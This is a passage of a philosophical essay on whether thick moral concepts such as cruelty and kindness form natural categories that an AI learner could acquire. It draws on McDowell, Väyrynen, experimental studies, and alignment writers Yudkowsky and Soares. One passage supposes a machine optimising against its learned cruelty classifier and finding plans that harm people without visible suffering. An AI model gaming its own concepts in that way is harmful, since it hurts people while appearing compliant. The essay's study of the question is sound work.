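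Some of the evidence comes from people who object to a thick word. Those who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to deny it, or even to ask whether she is. If the approval were part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, people could deny the sentence or turn it into a question without committing themselves to the approval, so it behaves more like a background assumption. Speakers also seem able to suspend the evaluation. For example, someone can enjoy a carnival, complain that it wasn't lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year. These judgements about sentences are disputed, and Felka and Franzén argue in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* that several features of thick terms count against treating their evaluations as background, though slurs may well work that way.

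Väyrynen also has to explain why the descriptive meaning of a thick word seems too weak to settle what the word applies to. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, he accepts that "cruel" applies only to things that have to do with causing suffering, which leaves most of the boundary open. But he denies that evaluation must fill the gap, because ordinary descriptive words leave gaps too. How painful we call an injury depends on how we weigh the intensity of the pain against its duration, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't fix the weights, so we take them from the context.

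He is also unconvinced by the argument from disagreement. Robert Nozick thought that just distributions respect entitlements, and John Rawls thought that they satisfy his two principles, yet the two seem to be arguing about the same thing. The proposed explanation is that both assume that just distributions, whatever they are, are good. However, Thrasymachus, the cynic in Plato's *Republic*, is contemptuous of justice, and he seems to be talking about the same subject as the people who praise it. If he is, a shared evaluation can't explain why they are all talking about the same subject.

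If Väyrynen is right about "cruel", sorting acts into cruel and not cruel is a non-evaluative classification. A learner that matched it would lack only the information that people disapprove of the cruel ones, which is an ordinary fact about people. This removes one obstacle to cruelty's being a natural abstraction, but others remain. "Head or thumb" is also a non-evaluative category, and no learner would form it unprompted. If context determines how much suffering makes an act cruel, human interests may determine the amount in each context. Väyrynen's view also covers only global evaluations, not embedded ones. "Courageous" could still require a goal that is worth the risk, and a learner would still have to judge that the child is worth it and the cigarettes are not.

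### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Philosophers had argued about these sentences mainly from their own intuitions. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, asked ordinary speakers. Their test comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. If you say "Zoe ate some of the cookies", people will infer that she left some, but you can add that you didn't mean that without contradicting yourself. If you say "This is a couch" and add that you aren't saying it is furniture, you seem to contradict yourself. Willemsen and Reuter wrote similar sentences with thick words, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy."

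The study recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training in what a contradiction is. Each participant saw one kind of sentence and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"). The sentences used six negative thick words, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "courageous" and "honest" but not "fair".

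| What the speaker takes back | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the particular context | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that the words usually carry, as with "some" | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
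| Part of the literal meaning, as with "couch" | 7.33 |

The evaluation in negative thick words was about as hard to cancel as literal meaning, while the evaluation in positive ones was noticeably easier to cancel. "Cruel", applied to behaviour, scored 8.05, the highest of the twelve words and almost the same as "couch". "Courageous" scored 5.38 and "honest" 5.12.

Willemsen and Reuter had predicted this difference between positive and negative words, but none of the philosophical accounts of thick concepts had. Perhaps people can easily imagine someone who is too honest, but not someone who is cruel to just the right degree. Willemsen and Reuter find this plausible but note that the difference also appeared for character, where it is harder to deny that honesty is good. They also suggest that participants may be reluctant to excuse a speaker who has insulted someone, because insults do harm.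 In that case, the high scores for negative words partly measure social disapproval of the speaker.

*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, had the speaker add that she meant the word "in a fully neutral way", to rule out that she was hinting at the opposite evaluation, for instance that Tom had been too honest. 700 native speakers each rated one sentence. Negative thick words again averaged well above the midpoint of 5. Positive ones averaged 4.90, but few ratings were near the middle. The most common were 1 and 9, as if participants understood the words in two different ways.

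Willemsen and colleagues explain this by what we expect of one another. We expect people to be reasonably honest and friendly, so we can call someone honest and mean only that he did what anyone should. We don't expect people to meet a minimum level of cruelty. In a second study, with 340 participants, negative behaviour differed from what people expected by 1.66 points, and positive behaviour by 0.91. In a third, participants read stories in which someone met or exceeded expectations, and they took a positive word to express little or no praise when he had only met them.

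These results are strong evidence against the idea that the evaluation in "cruel" is only a conversational suggestion, like the one about the cookies. They are much weaker evidence against Väyrynen, who agrees that a speaker can't cancel the evaluation so directly and claims only that she can suspend it in less direct ways, as in the carnival example. The test also may not measure meaning alone, because the thin words "good", "great" and "ideal" averaged only 5.57 in the neutral version, although they are evaluative in meaning if any words are.

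More importantly for natural abstractions, the participants judged what a speaker communicates with a word, not which acts the word covers. "Kraut" may be very hard to use without contempt, but it still refers to just the Germans. A more direct test would be to keep the suffering and the motive fixed, vary whether people think the act was justified, and see whether they stop calling it cruel.

### How much more there is to learn

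Suppose that evaluation does help to draw the boundary. The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a learner would then have to find out a great deal beyond the natural categories it already has. His argument appears in *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, a page on the website Arbital. The title states a proposition for debate, which is that a machine otherwise competent in English, if asked to "do the right thing", would understand "right" as we intend it.

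Yudkowsky measures a category by its algorithmic information, the length in bits of the shortest program that draws its boundary. Natural categories have short programs for a learner that only tries to predict the world and prefers simple hypotheses. Value-laden categories have long ones because human values are complicated and intelligence alone won't supply them, since a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. These categories seem simple to us only because we already have the values.

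He adds that if eighteen things matter to a category and only seventeen of them vary in the training data, the learner can't learn that the eighteenth matters. For example, if the victim visibly suffers in every case of cruelty in the training data, a machine may classify harm to a victim who shows no suffering as not cruel. If it then searches hard for plans that it doesn't classify as cruel, it is likely to find plans that harm people without visible suffering.

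A commenter on the Arbital page finds these arguments weak and objects that understanding language doesn't clearly require identifying natural categories. It would for a system that learned language only as a tool for predicting the world, but a system might learn in some other way. The commenter adds that a category containing more information takes proportionally more data to learn, which makes the problem harder without changing its nature. The commenter also doubts that a machine would need a complete formula for rightness to maximize. Like people, it could have an incomplete set of tentative views, some of them quite firm, such as that violating someone's autonomy is a serious matter.

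A more complex boundary does take more data to learn. Picking out one boundary from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely candidates takes 1,000 bits, and a yes-or-no verdict on a case supplies at most one bit. If the boundary takes 2,000 bits to pick out, the learner needs at least 2,000 verdicts. But even allowing for many uninformative cases, these numbers are small compared with the amount of text people have written.

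The objection about natural categories is more important here because it separates two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a machine can learn how people use the word "cruel", and the other is whether it would group the same acts together if it had never encountered the word. A machine that learned the word from millions of human sentences could apply it very well even if cruelty were as unnatural a category as "head or thumb", so its success would answer only the first question.

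More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of the eighteenth feature, because a feature that never varies in a thousand examples may not vary in a million. Human writing is better than most data here because people argue about awkward cases, such as whether it is cruel to boil a lobster, which can't scream. But the problem remains for acts that nobody has discussed yet, and a powerful machine might have many such options.

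## The view that no pattern is visible without sharing the evaluation

Yudkowsky thinks that a value-laden concept has a boundary, but that learning it takes a great deal of information. McDowell doubted that there is any such boundary to find in non-evaluative terms. On the third position, cruel acts seem unrelated to any learner who can't share the evaluation, even in imagination.

### McDowell's outsider

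In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell imagines a fairly cohesive community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who tries to work out when its members apply the word for it. The outsider can see and hear everything they can, but he has no feeling for the concerns that give the word its point. He records what happened each time they used the word and looks for something that would let him predict what they will say next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests "lewd" as an example. In that case, the outsider can't engage with the sexual morality that people normally convey when they call an open sexual display lewd.

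The Encyclopedia sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. If we could split an evaluative concept into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same cases, then someone could master where the concept applies without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could master where the concept applies without understanding the evaluation.
3. So we can't split the concept in that way.

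Mastering where a concept applies requires getting new cases right and recognizing one's own mistakes, not just memorizing old cases. Premise 1 is hard to deny, since an outsider who had the right description could simply use it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2.

An earlier paper, McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), provides some of the reasons for holding this view. It treats kindness as a sensitivity, something like a perceptual capacity, to what situations require of us. Suppose a father has one spare ticket and two children. He promised the ticket to one, but the other will cry if she is left behind. Giving it to her would spare her feelings, but McDowell would deny that this is genuine kindness, because a kind person also notices when someone's right matters more than someone else's disappointment. An outsider who tracked only gentleness towards people's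 feelings would therefore misapply the word "kind", and would need to understand fairness to correct the mistake. McDowell concluded that the virtues are all aspects of a single sensitivity. Ordinary speakers, who happily call people kind but unfair, may not go that far, but the weaker claim that where one thick concept applies often depends on where others do is still plausible.

McDowell also thought that nobody could write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike its own author as wrong. He didn't accept that people who apply a word consistently must be following some rule, whether or not they can state it, and he used an example from Wittgenstein to explain why. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, and then continues 1,004, 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before.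 Any finite stretch of behaviour fits more than one rule, so the behaviour can't show that a particular rule was guiding it all along. McDowell's opponents picture a mechanism in the mind that guarantees the right continuation, and he thought that this picture always goes beyond the evidence.

This is a version of the problem that faced the learner who had seen fifty labelled acts, and it arises for every concept. McDowell accepted this, and held that even arithmetic rests on inclinations that people acquire in training and can't fully justify from outside the practice. But people everywhere who learn to add 2 agree about what follows 1,000, and so do machines. If the concept of cruelty depends on shared inclinations only in the way that addition does, very different learners might still converge on it. The rule-following argument shows that a learner needs some inclination to go on in one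 way rather than another, but not that a learner must care about suffering to have the inclination that "cruel" requires.

### From the outsider to shapelessness

Cruelty might still be like water, which people could tell from other liquids for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O. An outsider who investigated cruel acts might find a non-evaluative description that covers exactly those acts.

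The argument must rule out this possibility, because such a description would give the outsider all he needs. Premise 2 must therefore mean that the outsider would fail however much he investigated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly takes the argument's real conclusion to be shapelessness, the thesis that no similarity that can be stated in non-evaluative terms unites the cases an evaluative concept covers. This is a much stronger claim than that dictionaries can't define "cruel", because it means there is no such similarity to find.

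Investigation can also reveal that there is no common structure, as when chemists found that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals. But with both water and jade, there was something to investigate before anyone knew the answer. Samples of water boiled and froze at the same temperatures, which suggested a common structure. Someone who expects to find a common structure underlying cruelty should be able to point to similar regularities, such as a characteristic effect on victims or a shared history among cruel people. The mere possibility of a discovery keeps the question open but gives us no reason to expect a positive answer.

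Shapelessness is compatible with supervenience. In a passage central to *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011), McDowell points out that supervenience requires only that we can find a lower-level difference whenever we judge two cases differently. It doesn't require that all the cases we judge alike have anything in common at that level. McDowell adds that coining a neutral word for the cruel acts might not help, because people might be unable to learn it without first mastering "cruel".

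If cruelty is shapeless, it can't be a natural latent over non-evaluative observables. Suppose that it were one, that X₁ is a description of what one person did to another, and that X₂ is a description of how the other person behaved afterwards. By redundancy, either description alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about whether the episode was cruel, so the two descriptions must carry information about each other:

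I(X₁; X₂) ≥ H(Λ) − 2ε

Here I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one observable gives about the other. If one episode in ten is cruel, H(Λ) is about 0.47 bits, and with an ε of 0.01 the two descriptions must share at least 0.45 bits. The cruel episodes would then have something non-evaluative in common, because conduct of one sort would reliably go with an aftermath of another sort. An outsider could find this pattern by checking which conduct predicts which aftermath, without disapproving of anything. This would contradict shapelessness, the view that there is no such pattern to find.

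The derivation works only in one direction, since a concept may have a non-evaluative shape and still be one that no learner would form, such as "head or thumb". It also covers only observables that leave out people's verdicts. An outsider can record that the villagers call an act cruel, whatever he feels about the act, and a pattern that includes such facts could exist even if the acts alone formed no pattern.

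### What unites Little's cases?

Margaret Little's cases are the usual evidence for shapelessness. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and leaving someone off a guest list can all be cruel, but the pain of a spinal tap is not. She thinks we need the concept of cruelty itself to say why.

We can try to define cruelty without using an evaluation. "Causes suffering" is not enough by itself, because the spinal tap may hurt more than the teasing. Requiring that the suffering not benefit the sufferer excludes the spinal tap. But ending a love affair often hurts someone without benefiting them, and it isn't usually cruel. We could also require that no sufficient good justify the suffering, but judging that requires an evaluation.

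A description of the agent's state of mind does better. Perhaps an act is cruel when it causes suffering that the agent wants or doesn't mind. This fits the man who kicks the dog, and the tease who sees that his victim is close to tears and carries on. It leaves out a doctor who would use a painless method if she had one. It also sensibly separates leaving someone off the guest list to hurt her, which is cruel, from forgetting her, which is only thoughtless unless the forgetting shows how little she mattered. Wanting and minding are psychological states, and an outsider can ascribe them without approving or disapproving of anybody.

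But a father might weep while he beats his son because he believes it is good for the boy's soul. He minds the boy's pain a great deal, and many people would still call the beating cruel. A surgeon might have stopped minding his patients' pain years ago but never cause more than the operation requires. He is cold, but his operations aren't cruel. If we say instead that a cruel act causes more suffering than its purpose justifies, we get both cases right, but only by evaluating the purposes.

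Little would expect such attempts to fail, and this one did. But the description in terms of wanting and minding got most of the cases right, which would be surprising if the cruel acts had nothing in common. Wentworth allows natural abstractions to have blurred edges, so a learner that grouped acts this way might have a concept close to ours even though it got the father's case wrong. A defender of shapelessness can answer that errors matter most in cases where people disagree about what justifies what.

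### Pains, horses and limbs

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, questions what would follow even if nobody could say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel". This would show that no non-evaluative description covers them all only if "cruel" is itself evaluative in meaning, which is disputed. If its meaning is purely descriptive, as Väyrynen thinks it may be, then "they are all cruel" already states a non-evaluative similarity.

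He argues that this is true of many words, not just of "cruel" and "pain". Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in independent terms. In biology, if an experimenter disables a gene, the structure it normally helps to build may develop anyway, because other genes do the same job. The same molecular change can also have different effects in different circumstances. An anatomist's categories therefore needn't match any similarity that we could describe without anatomy, yet nobody concludes that "limb" is an evaluative term.

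Horses and limbs are the kind of thing that the natural abstractions hypothesis is supposed to cover. A learner can form the concept "horse" without defining it in vocabulary it already has, because horses resemble one another and the resemblance is useful for prediction. So the fact that other terms can't fully capture cruelty is no evidence against its being a natural abstraction.

Roberts anticipates part of this reply. Animals may have no physical similarity that unites them all, she says, but they share the non-evaluative feature of being animals. She thinks the cases of an evaluative concept share only an evaluative feature. This draws the right distinction but assumes that the concept in question is evaluative, so it won't persuade anyone who agrees with Väyrynen about "cruel". Evidence about outsiders would help. People with no interest in horses easily learn to pick them out. If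 people with no sense of why cruelty matters could do the same with cruel acts, it would make little difference whether we called the similarity evaluative, so both sides have to return to premise 2.

### Can the outsider succeed?

Roberts points out that premise 2 could mean either that an outsider is very unlikely to master the concept or that he can't possibly do so. The weaker claim is compatible with analyses like Elstein and Hurka's, on which the just distributions may share non-evaluative properties that the meaning of "just" leaves open. An outsider could in principle detect these properties, but it would be far easier to do so by making the evaluations oneself, so his failure would show only that the task is hard.

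Philosophers who think that thick concepts are irreducibly thick need the stronger claim, and Roberts uses the example of tact to explain what it commits them to. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but also to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually rude, but it may be tactful if he is about to make an embarrassing blunder. We can say roughly what tact concerns, such as other people's feelings. But on this view, no formula specifies in advance which features will make an act tactful, so we have to evaluate each case. An outsider fails to see the pattern because there is no non-evaluative property for him to detect.

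Shapelessness doesn't by itself prove that the description and the evaluation are inseparable. Roberts takes an example from Blackburn, who thinks they can be separated. Blackburn imagines people who say "fat" with a sneer but exempt Pavarotti because they admire him so much. An outsider who noticed that the sneering word applies only to fat people would still apply it to people the speakers exempt. The description is distinct from the sneer, but the speakers' attitude helps determine whom the word covers, and there may be no rule about which kinds of admiration earn an exemption. A learner therefore faces much the same difficulty whether or not the description and the evaluation are distinct.

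Roberts doesn't claim to have shown that evaluative concepts are shapeless. She says McDowell never claimed to have shown it either, and that he was trying to remove a prejudice against the idea. She thinks there is no conclusive argument against it.

Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, looks for a positive argument, and his main example is kindness. Refusing chocolate to a child who longs for it might be cruel, but it might be kind if it protects her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all. Each new fact can reverse the verdict. An outsider might list the combinations of features that make an act kind, then meet an act that has all the features in one of those combinations and another that makes it cruel. In Kirchin's term, the concept "outruns" any list of descriptions.

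Kirchin then asks what it would take for an evaluative concept to outrun every description. If there were only 20,005 ways for an act to be kind, a diligent outsider could list them all. So outrunning requires infinitely many *ways* of being kind, not just infinitely many kind acts. Kirchin finds no evidence for this except cases like the chocolate, and he thinks these seem to go on forever only to someone who already believes that no description could capture kindness. He therefore rejects as question-begging both the claim that evaluative concepts will outrun every description and the more cautious claim that they probably will. People with the opposite hunch can point to the many phenomena that seemed hopelessly varied until science unified them.

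Even if there are infinitely many ways of being kind, an outsider who doesn't share the evaluation might still learn to recognize them. There are infinitely many grammatical English sentences, with no limit on the variety of their structures, but a finite grammar generates them. Learners generalize from examples rather than just memorizing them. The outsider would fail only if the ways of being kind were infinite and also followed no principle that he could learn.

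Kirchin defends a weaker version of the argument, which concerns confidence. An outsider who thinks about cases like the chocolate will realize that even if his list is complete, he can never know that it is. He should become less sure of himself with each new case. Competent speakers, by contrast, generally trust their grasp of kindness, though they make mistakes about it. Kirchin thinks this confidence would be puzzling if they were tracking a non-evaluative pattern they could neither state nor check, and that it makes sense if they are simply tracking kindness. He regards this as some support for his view, not proof. The support seems fairly weak, since he has to allow that people might track a descriptive pattern they can't articulate, as they do with grammar.

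Real anthropologists learn alien concepts by imagining what it is like to belong to the community and by drawing on similar concepts of their own. Kirchin doesn't count that as success for an outsider, because an anthropologist who does it is becoming an insider. This is consistent with his argument, but it means that hardly any human could serve as a counterexample, since anyone who succeeded might have entered into the evaluation on the way. A clean test would need a predictor that we knew had not done so, and it is disputed whether a language model trained on human writing would qualify.

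### Williams on reflection

Williams was sympathetic to McDowell's argument about the outsider. He imagined a "hypertraditional society", as homogeneous and unreflective as a society can be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Its members use thick concepts but no thin ones, so they might call an act dishonourable but never ask whether dishonourable acts are wrong. Williams allowed that their judgements could be true and amount to knowledge.

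Now suppose one of them begins to wonder whether this is the right way to live. He needs thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" to step back from his society's practices, and once he has them he may reject the code of honour altogether. Williams thought the man might then lose the old concept of dishonour. If so, he can no longer judge anything dishonourable in the old sense, and he loses knowledge he used to have without discovering that his belief was false. This is why Williams said that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

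One objection is that people can give up an outlook and keep its concepts. A woman who has left a strict church may no longer think blasphemy is wrong, but she can still tell which jokes her old congregation would call blasphemous. She shows that someone can apply a thick concept well without endorsing it. She isn't a counterexample to McDowell, though, since she once shared the evaluation and can still enter into it in imagination. So if outsiders lack anything, they lack access to a point of view, which they could have without agreeing with it.

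Many philosophers think that nobody can grasp a thick concept without already grasping "good" and "bad". If they are right, Williams's hypertraditional society couldn't exist as he describes it. An outsider might also be able to work out for himself what is good or bad, and so have more to go on than McDowell allowed.

If Williams was right about honour, it would be a poor candidate for a natural abstraction, because a concept that the structure of the environment favours should survive critical reflection. People keep the concept of water after learning chemistry, for example. Cruelty seems closer to water than to honour. People who reflected on slavery or bear-baiting kept the concept of cruelty, and many applied it more widely than before.

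### Disputed patterns

People in our society often argue about what their words cover, unlike people in Williams's imaginary society. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the essentially contested concept, one whose proper use is permanently disputed by competent users. He imagined a sport in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points system to decide it. Each team has a distinctive style, and its supporters insist that this style makes for the best play. The supporters all understand the game and are arguing about the same title, but the rules can't settle the argument. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice were like this. He required such concepts to be evaluative, since people compete over them only because deserving the name is an achievement.

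Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept and a conception explains how people who disagree deeply can still be discussing the same thing. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those. If his children convince him that something he thought fair is unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He gave them the *concept* of fairness. His own view of what fairness requires is one *conception* of it, and his children may come to hold a better one.

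Gallie ties contestability to evaluation, and Roberts has suggested that contestability and shapelessness together may be a mark of the evaluative. Väyrynen doubts this, because many ordinary words also have standards that vary with context. An old bumblebee is much younger than an old redwood, and there is no age that all old things share. But once we know we are talking about redwoods, the old ones do have something in common. He thinks "selfish" may work in the same way. If the context determines how far one may put one's own happiness ahead of other people's, then all selfish acts exceed that limit, and an outsider can understand what the limit is. People can dispute which standard the context calls for, but they can do that with "tall" as well. Väyrynen speculates that much of what philosophers call essential contestability is disagreement of this kind.

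He offers this only as a speculation, and it seems incomplete. Two people who disagree about whether a man is tall will usually stop once they know whether he wants to play basketball or ride racehorses. But two people can agree completely about why they are discussing an inheritance and still argue for years about whether it was fair, because they disagree about what *ought* to set the standard. If people's values select the standard, then evaluation still affects which cases the word covers, through the context. This doesn't undermine Väyrynen's point that each standard, once chosen, may pick out a pattern that is easy to describe.

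Whether people agree about how to apply a concept doesn't show whether the things it applies to share a non-evaluative pattern. In Williams's society everyone agrees about what is dishonourable, but if McDowell is right, an outsider who studied the acts could find nothing that united them. The egalitarian and the believer in desert, who would split forty coins differently, may never agree about justice, but an outsider could learn either rule in a few minutes.

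In principle we could tell the two situations apart by training a predictor on one person's verdicts and testing it on cases that person has not yet judged. If the word's use follows no non-evaluative pattern, a predictor given only non-evaluative descriptions should keep failing, however many verdicts it is trained on. If the pattern is merely disputed, separate predictors should succeed for the egalitarian and the believer in desert, but make conflicting predictions about the coins. A learner could then acquire both concepts and identify who held each, but could not determine from those verdicts which one was really fairness.

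The two coin-splitters don't show the repeated confusion that Wentworth treats as a sign that a word misses the natural boundaries. Each can say exactly how the other would divide the forty coins and why he himself thinks that division would be unjust.

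## The view that the patterns are real but exist only in human practices

On the fourth position, someone who doesn't share the evaluation in a thick concept can still study the pattern behind it, generally by studying human societies. For example, an outsider could learn the egalitarian's rule for dividing coins in a few minutes, but he would have to learn it from people. Nothing about the coins, or the work that earned them, would suggest the rule to someone who had never seen people share things.

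### How people can make something real

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explained how people can create facts by agreeing on them. Everest's height doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but certain pieces of paper are money only because people collectively accept a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Whether you have twenty dollars in your pocket is still an objective question, and you can be wrong about it.

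Money is therefore a social kind, a category that exists because people hold certain beliefs, follow certain rules or maintain certain institutions. It can also come close to being a natural latent. Suppose a learner visits many market towns, some of which use shells as money. The two observables are what traders accept on the north side of the market and what traders accept on the south side. The learner can tell from either side alone whether shells are money in that town. Once it knows this, it can infer little more about one trader's willingness to take shells from another's. Both conditions nearly hold, although the learner could not have discovered any of this by examining the shells.

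Human practices can also make a category useful for prediction when nobody would otherwise form it, such as Wentworth's "head or thumb". If a government made employers pay compensation only for injuries to the head or thumb, employers would buy helmets and thumb guards, and lawyers would argue about where the thumb ends. A learner would then need the category to predict what employers and lawyers do.

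Ron Mallon's *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016) describes how this can happen to categories of people. Everyone in a society recognizes some category, has beliefs about its members, and knows that everyone else has those beliefs too. People treat the members accordingly, and the members adapt to the treatment they expect. For example, if a society wrongly believed that left-handed people were bad with money, and nobody would lend to them, they would own fewer houses and businesses than other people. A learner could then predict a good deal about someone's finances from which hand they write with. Mallon draws on Boyd's account of kinds. In this case shared beliefs keep the cluster of traits together, as interbreeding does for a species.

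But cruelty doesn't seem to work like money. If everyone in a town accepts shells as money, then shells are money there. Flogging servants may be cruel even if everyone in the town accepts it as harmless discipline. Someone who thinks cruelty is a social kind must explain how a whole society can be wrong about it.

Other social kinds provide a better model. An economy can be in recession before anybody has the idea of a recession, although there would be no recessions if people didn't trade. Muhammad Ali Khalidi's "Three Kinds of Social Kinds" (2015) groups recessions with racism because neither requires people to have any attitude towards the kind itself. Money does require such attitudes, but not towards each banknote, so a note that fell behind the printing press and was never seen can still be money. Being prime minister also requires attitudes towards the particular person. If cruelty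 is social at all, it belongs with racism and recessions, so flogging could be cruel in a town with no word for cruelty. Legal rules on consent are more like money.

### Naming people changes them

People, unlike quarks, often react to how others classify them. Ian Hacking called the result a looping effect in "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995). The people in a category learn about it and change, and then experts have to revise the category to fit them. One of his examples was multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it again around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17, and having many personalities had become an expected symptom.

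Child abuse, another of his examples, is closer to thick concepts. In 1962, American doctors led by C. Henry Kempe described the "battered-child syndrome", which they could often recognize from X-rays of old fractures. Over the next two decades, people extended the idea of child abuse to sexual abuse and much else, and some adults came to see their own childhoods in a new way. Hacking accepted that the injuries were real. He was interested in how the category kept changing and how the changes affected people who learned that they belonged to it.

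Looping is a problem for a learner because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that the agents share one probability distribution over the evidence, and looping changes that distribution. A machine trained on court records from 1950 would probably predict the verdicts of 1990 badly. Treating the classification as one of the causes could reduce the problem, just as economists include people's expectations in models of inflation. Looping doesn't always make a category less stable. Mallon argued in an earlier essay that when everyone knows what others expect of people in a role, this knowledge can keep the role stable for a long time.

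Condemning something as cruel can also change how people do it. The political scientist Darius Rejali argued in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that when journalists and human rights groups are watching, torturers tend to switch to methods that leave no marks. Scars would then be a good sign of torture in old records but not in new ones. Yudkowsky worried about features that never vary in the training data, and here the practice of condemning torture causes such a feature to start varying.

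### What a thick concept takes for granted

The sociologist Gabriel Abend thinks thick concepts depend on institutions more deeply than thin ones do. In "Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain" (2011), he complained that psychologists and neuroscientists who study moral judgement nearly always ask their subjects whether an act is right, permissible or appropriate. These are thin concepts, and it may seem plausible that all humans have an innate ability to apply them. But Abend argued that people can use thick concepts such as exploitation and dignity only where certain institutions and cultural understandings already exist. If so, an innate moral capacity shared by all humans could not explain these concepts, and adding a few thick words to the experiments would not fix the problem.

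The argument works well for some concepts. Nobody can commit sacrilege where nothing is sacred, or behave unprofessionally where there are no professions. A learner that knew everything about human bodies and nothing about religion would have no use for the concept of sacrilege.

Abend's argument is less convincing for cruelty. Pulling the legs off spiders is cruel and requires no institution. Leaving someone off a guest list to hurt her does require a custom of inviting guests, but the custom only makes one way of being cruel possible. The chemical industry likewise makes some ways of murdering people possible, and we wouldn't conclude that the concept of murder presupposes a chemical industry. A defender of Abend could answer that people also need some shared understanding of who counts as a victim and which pains are part of ordinary life. That may be true, but this understanding could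 vary from place to place while the rest of the concept stayed the same.

### The argument about niceness

Alignment researchers have had a similar argument about kindness. Some hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for getting on with them, would come to care about others roughly as people do. They point out that selection has not turned all humans into sociopaths, because people are good at detecting partners who don't really care about them, and those partners do worse as a result. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares (2022) gives four reasons to reject this hope.

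His first point is that caring about others is only one way to get the benefits our ancestors got from it, which he takes to be mainly alliances and trust. An agent could also get them by building a long record of honesty or letting its partners inspect its thoughts. His second point is that human kindness depends on many particular details, such as how much of another's goals people adopt, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. A very different mind would probably differ in these details, and we might not recognize the result as kindness.

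The third reason is empathy. Soares finds it plausible that people model one another with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain easily causes something like pain. An AI with a different architecture might have no equivalent. Finally, he expects an AI to notice and resolve its internal conflicts. An AI that is kind to a person in front of its camera but not to people far away might resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by abandoning it, and a small difference in how it reflects could decide which.

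A commenter on the post replied that an agent that already cares about others, and endorses doing so, would try to avoid resolutions that destroy this value. Soares's worry therefore applies mainly to the period before the agent endorses the value. The same commenter agreed that human kindness depends on our evolutionary history but said that the design of human minds screens this history off. Someone who understood the design could try to reproduce kindness without repeating the evolution that led to it. Similarly, a learner that only has to *recognize* kindness can study how people behave now without knowing how many calories our ancestors ate.

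Most of Soares's argument is about whether an AI would be kind, which is a different question from whether it would have the concept of kindness. A con man, for example, may understand trust very well. The first and fourth reasons are about motives and have little bearing on the concept. The second and third are more relevant because they suggest that a mind without our settings and our empathy would not arrive at our category by examining itself, though it might still do so by examining us.

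In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy arose because early humans predicted their neighbours by using their own brains as a template. They think evolution never completely separated this pretence from people's own feelings, which would explain why you may wince when you see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI starts without toes or a brain like ours, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. These aliens might feel loyalty in exact proportion to shared ancestry, 50 percent for one relative and 12.5 percent for another, and never develop a general goodwill that could extend to strangers.

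Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human concern for outsiders depended partly on cultural accident. They think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing, played an important part in ending most slavery. The belief may have spread partly because it obliged Christians to convert foreigners. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people would have reached the same conclusion by any route, but they don't think history supports this. They guess that many aliens would never reach it, and they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

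The historical evidence is mixed. Many Christians defended slavery for centuries, and Mohists in ancient China and Buddhists in India arrived at forms of universal concern without the Christian God. We also can't infer from one planet's history how often minds elsewhere would take the same path. But the argument is still useful, because who counts as a victim may be an especially contingent part of cruelty. Two societies might agree that it is cruel to hurt somebody for fun but disagree about whether a slave, a foreigner or a lobster counts as somebody.

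One critic of such lists of accidents draws the opposite conclusion from them. Nobody chose humans as an example because they were unusually kind, so if we can find five separate quirks that each made humans kinder, we should expect other species to have their own quirks with the same effect. This is a good reply to the claim that kindness must be extremely rare, but it doesn't show that other species' kindness would cover the same cases as ours.

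There may also be a simple core beneath the details. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes that a key feature of niceness is responding directly to the preferences of others. On this view, if some aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them. He leaves open whether AIs will be nice.

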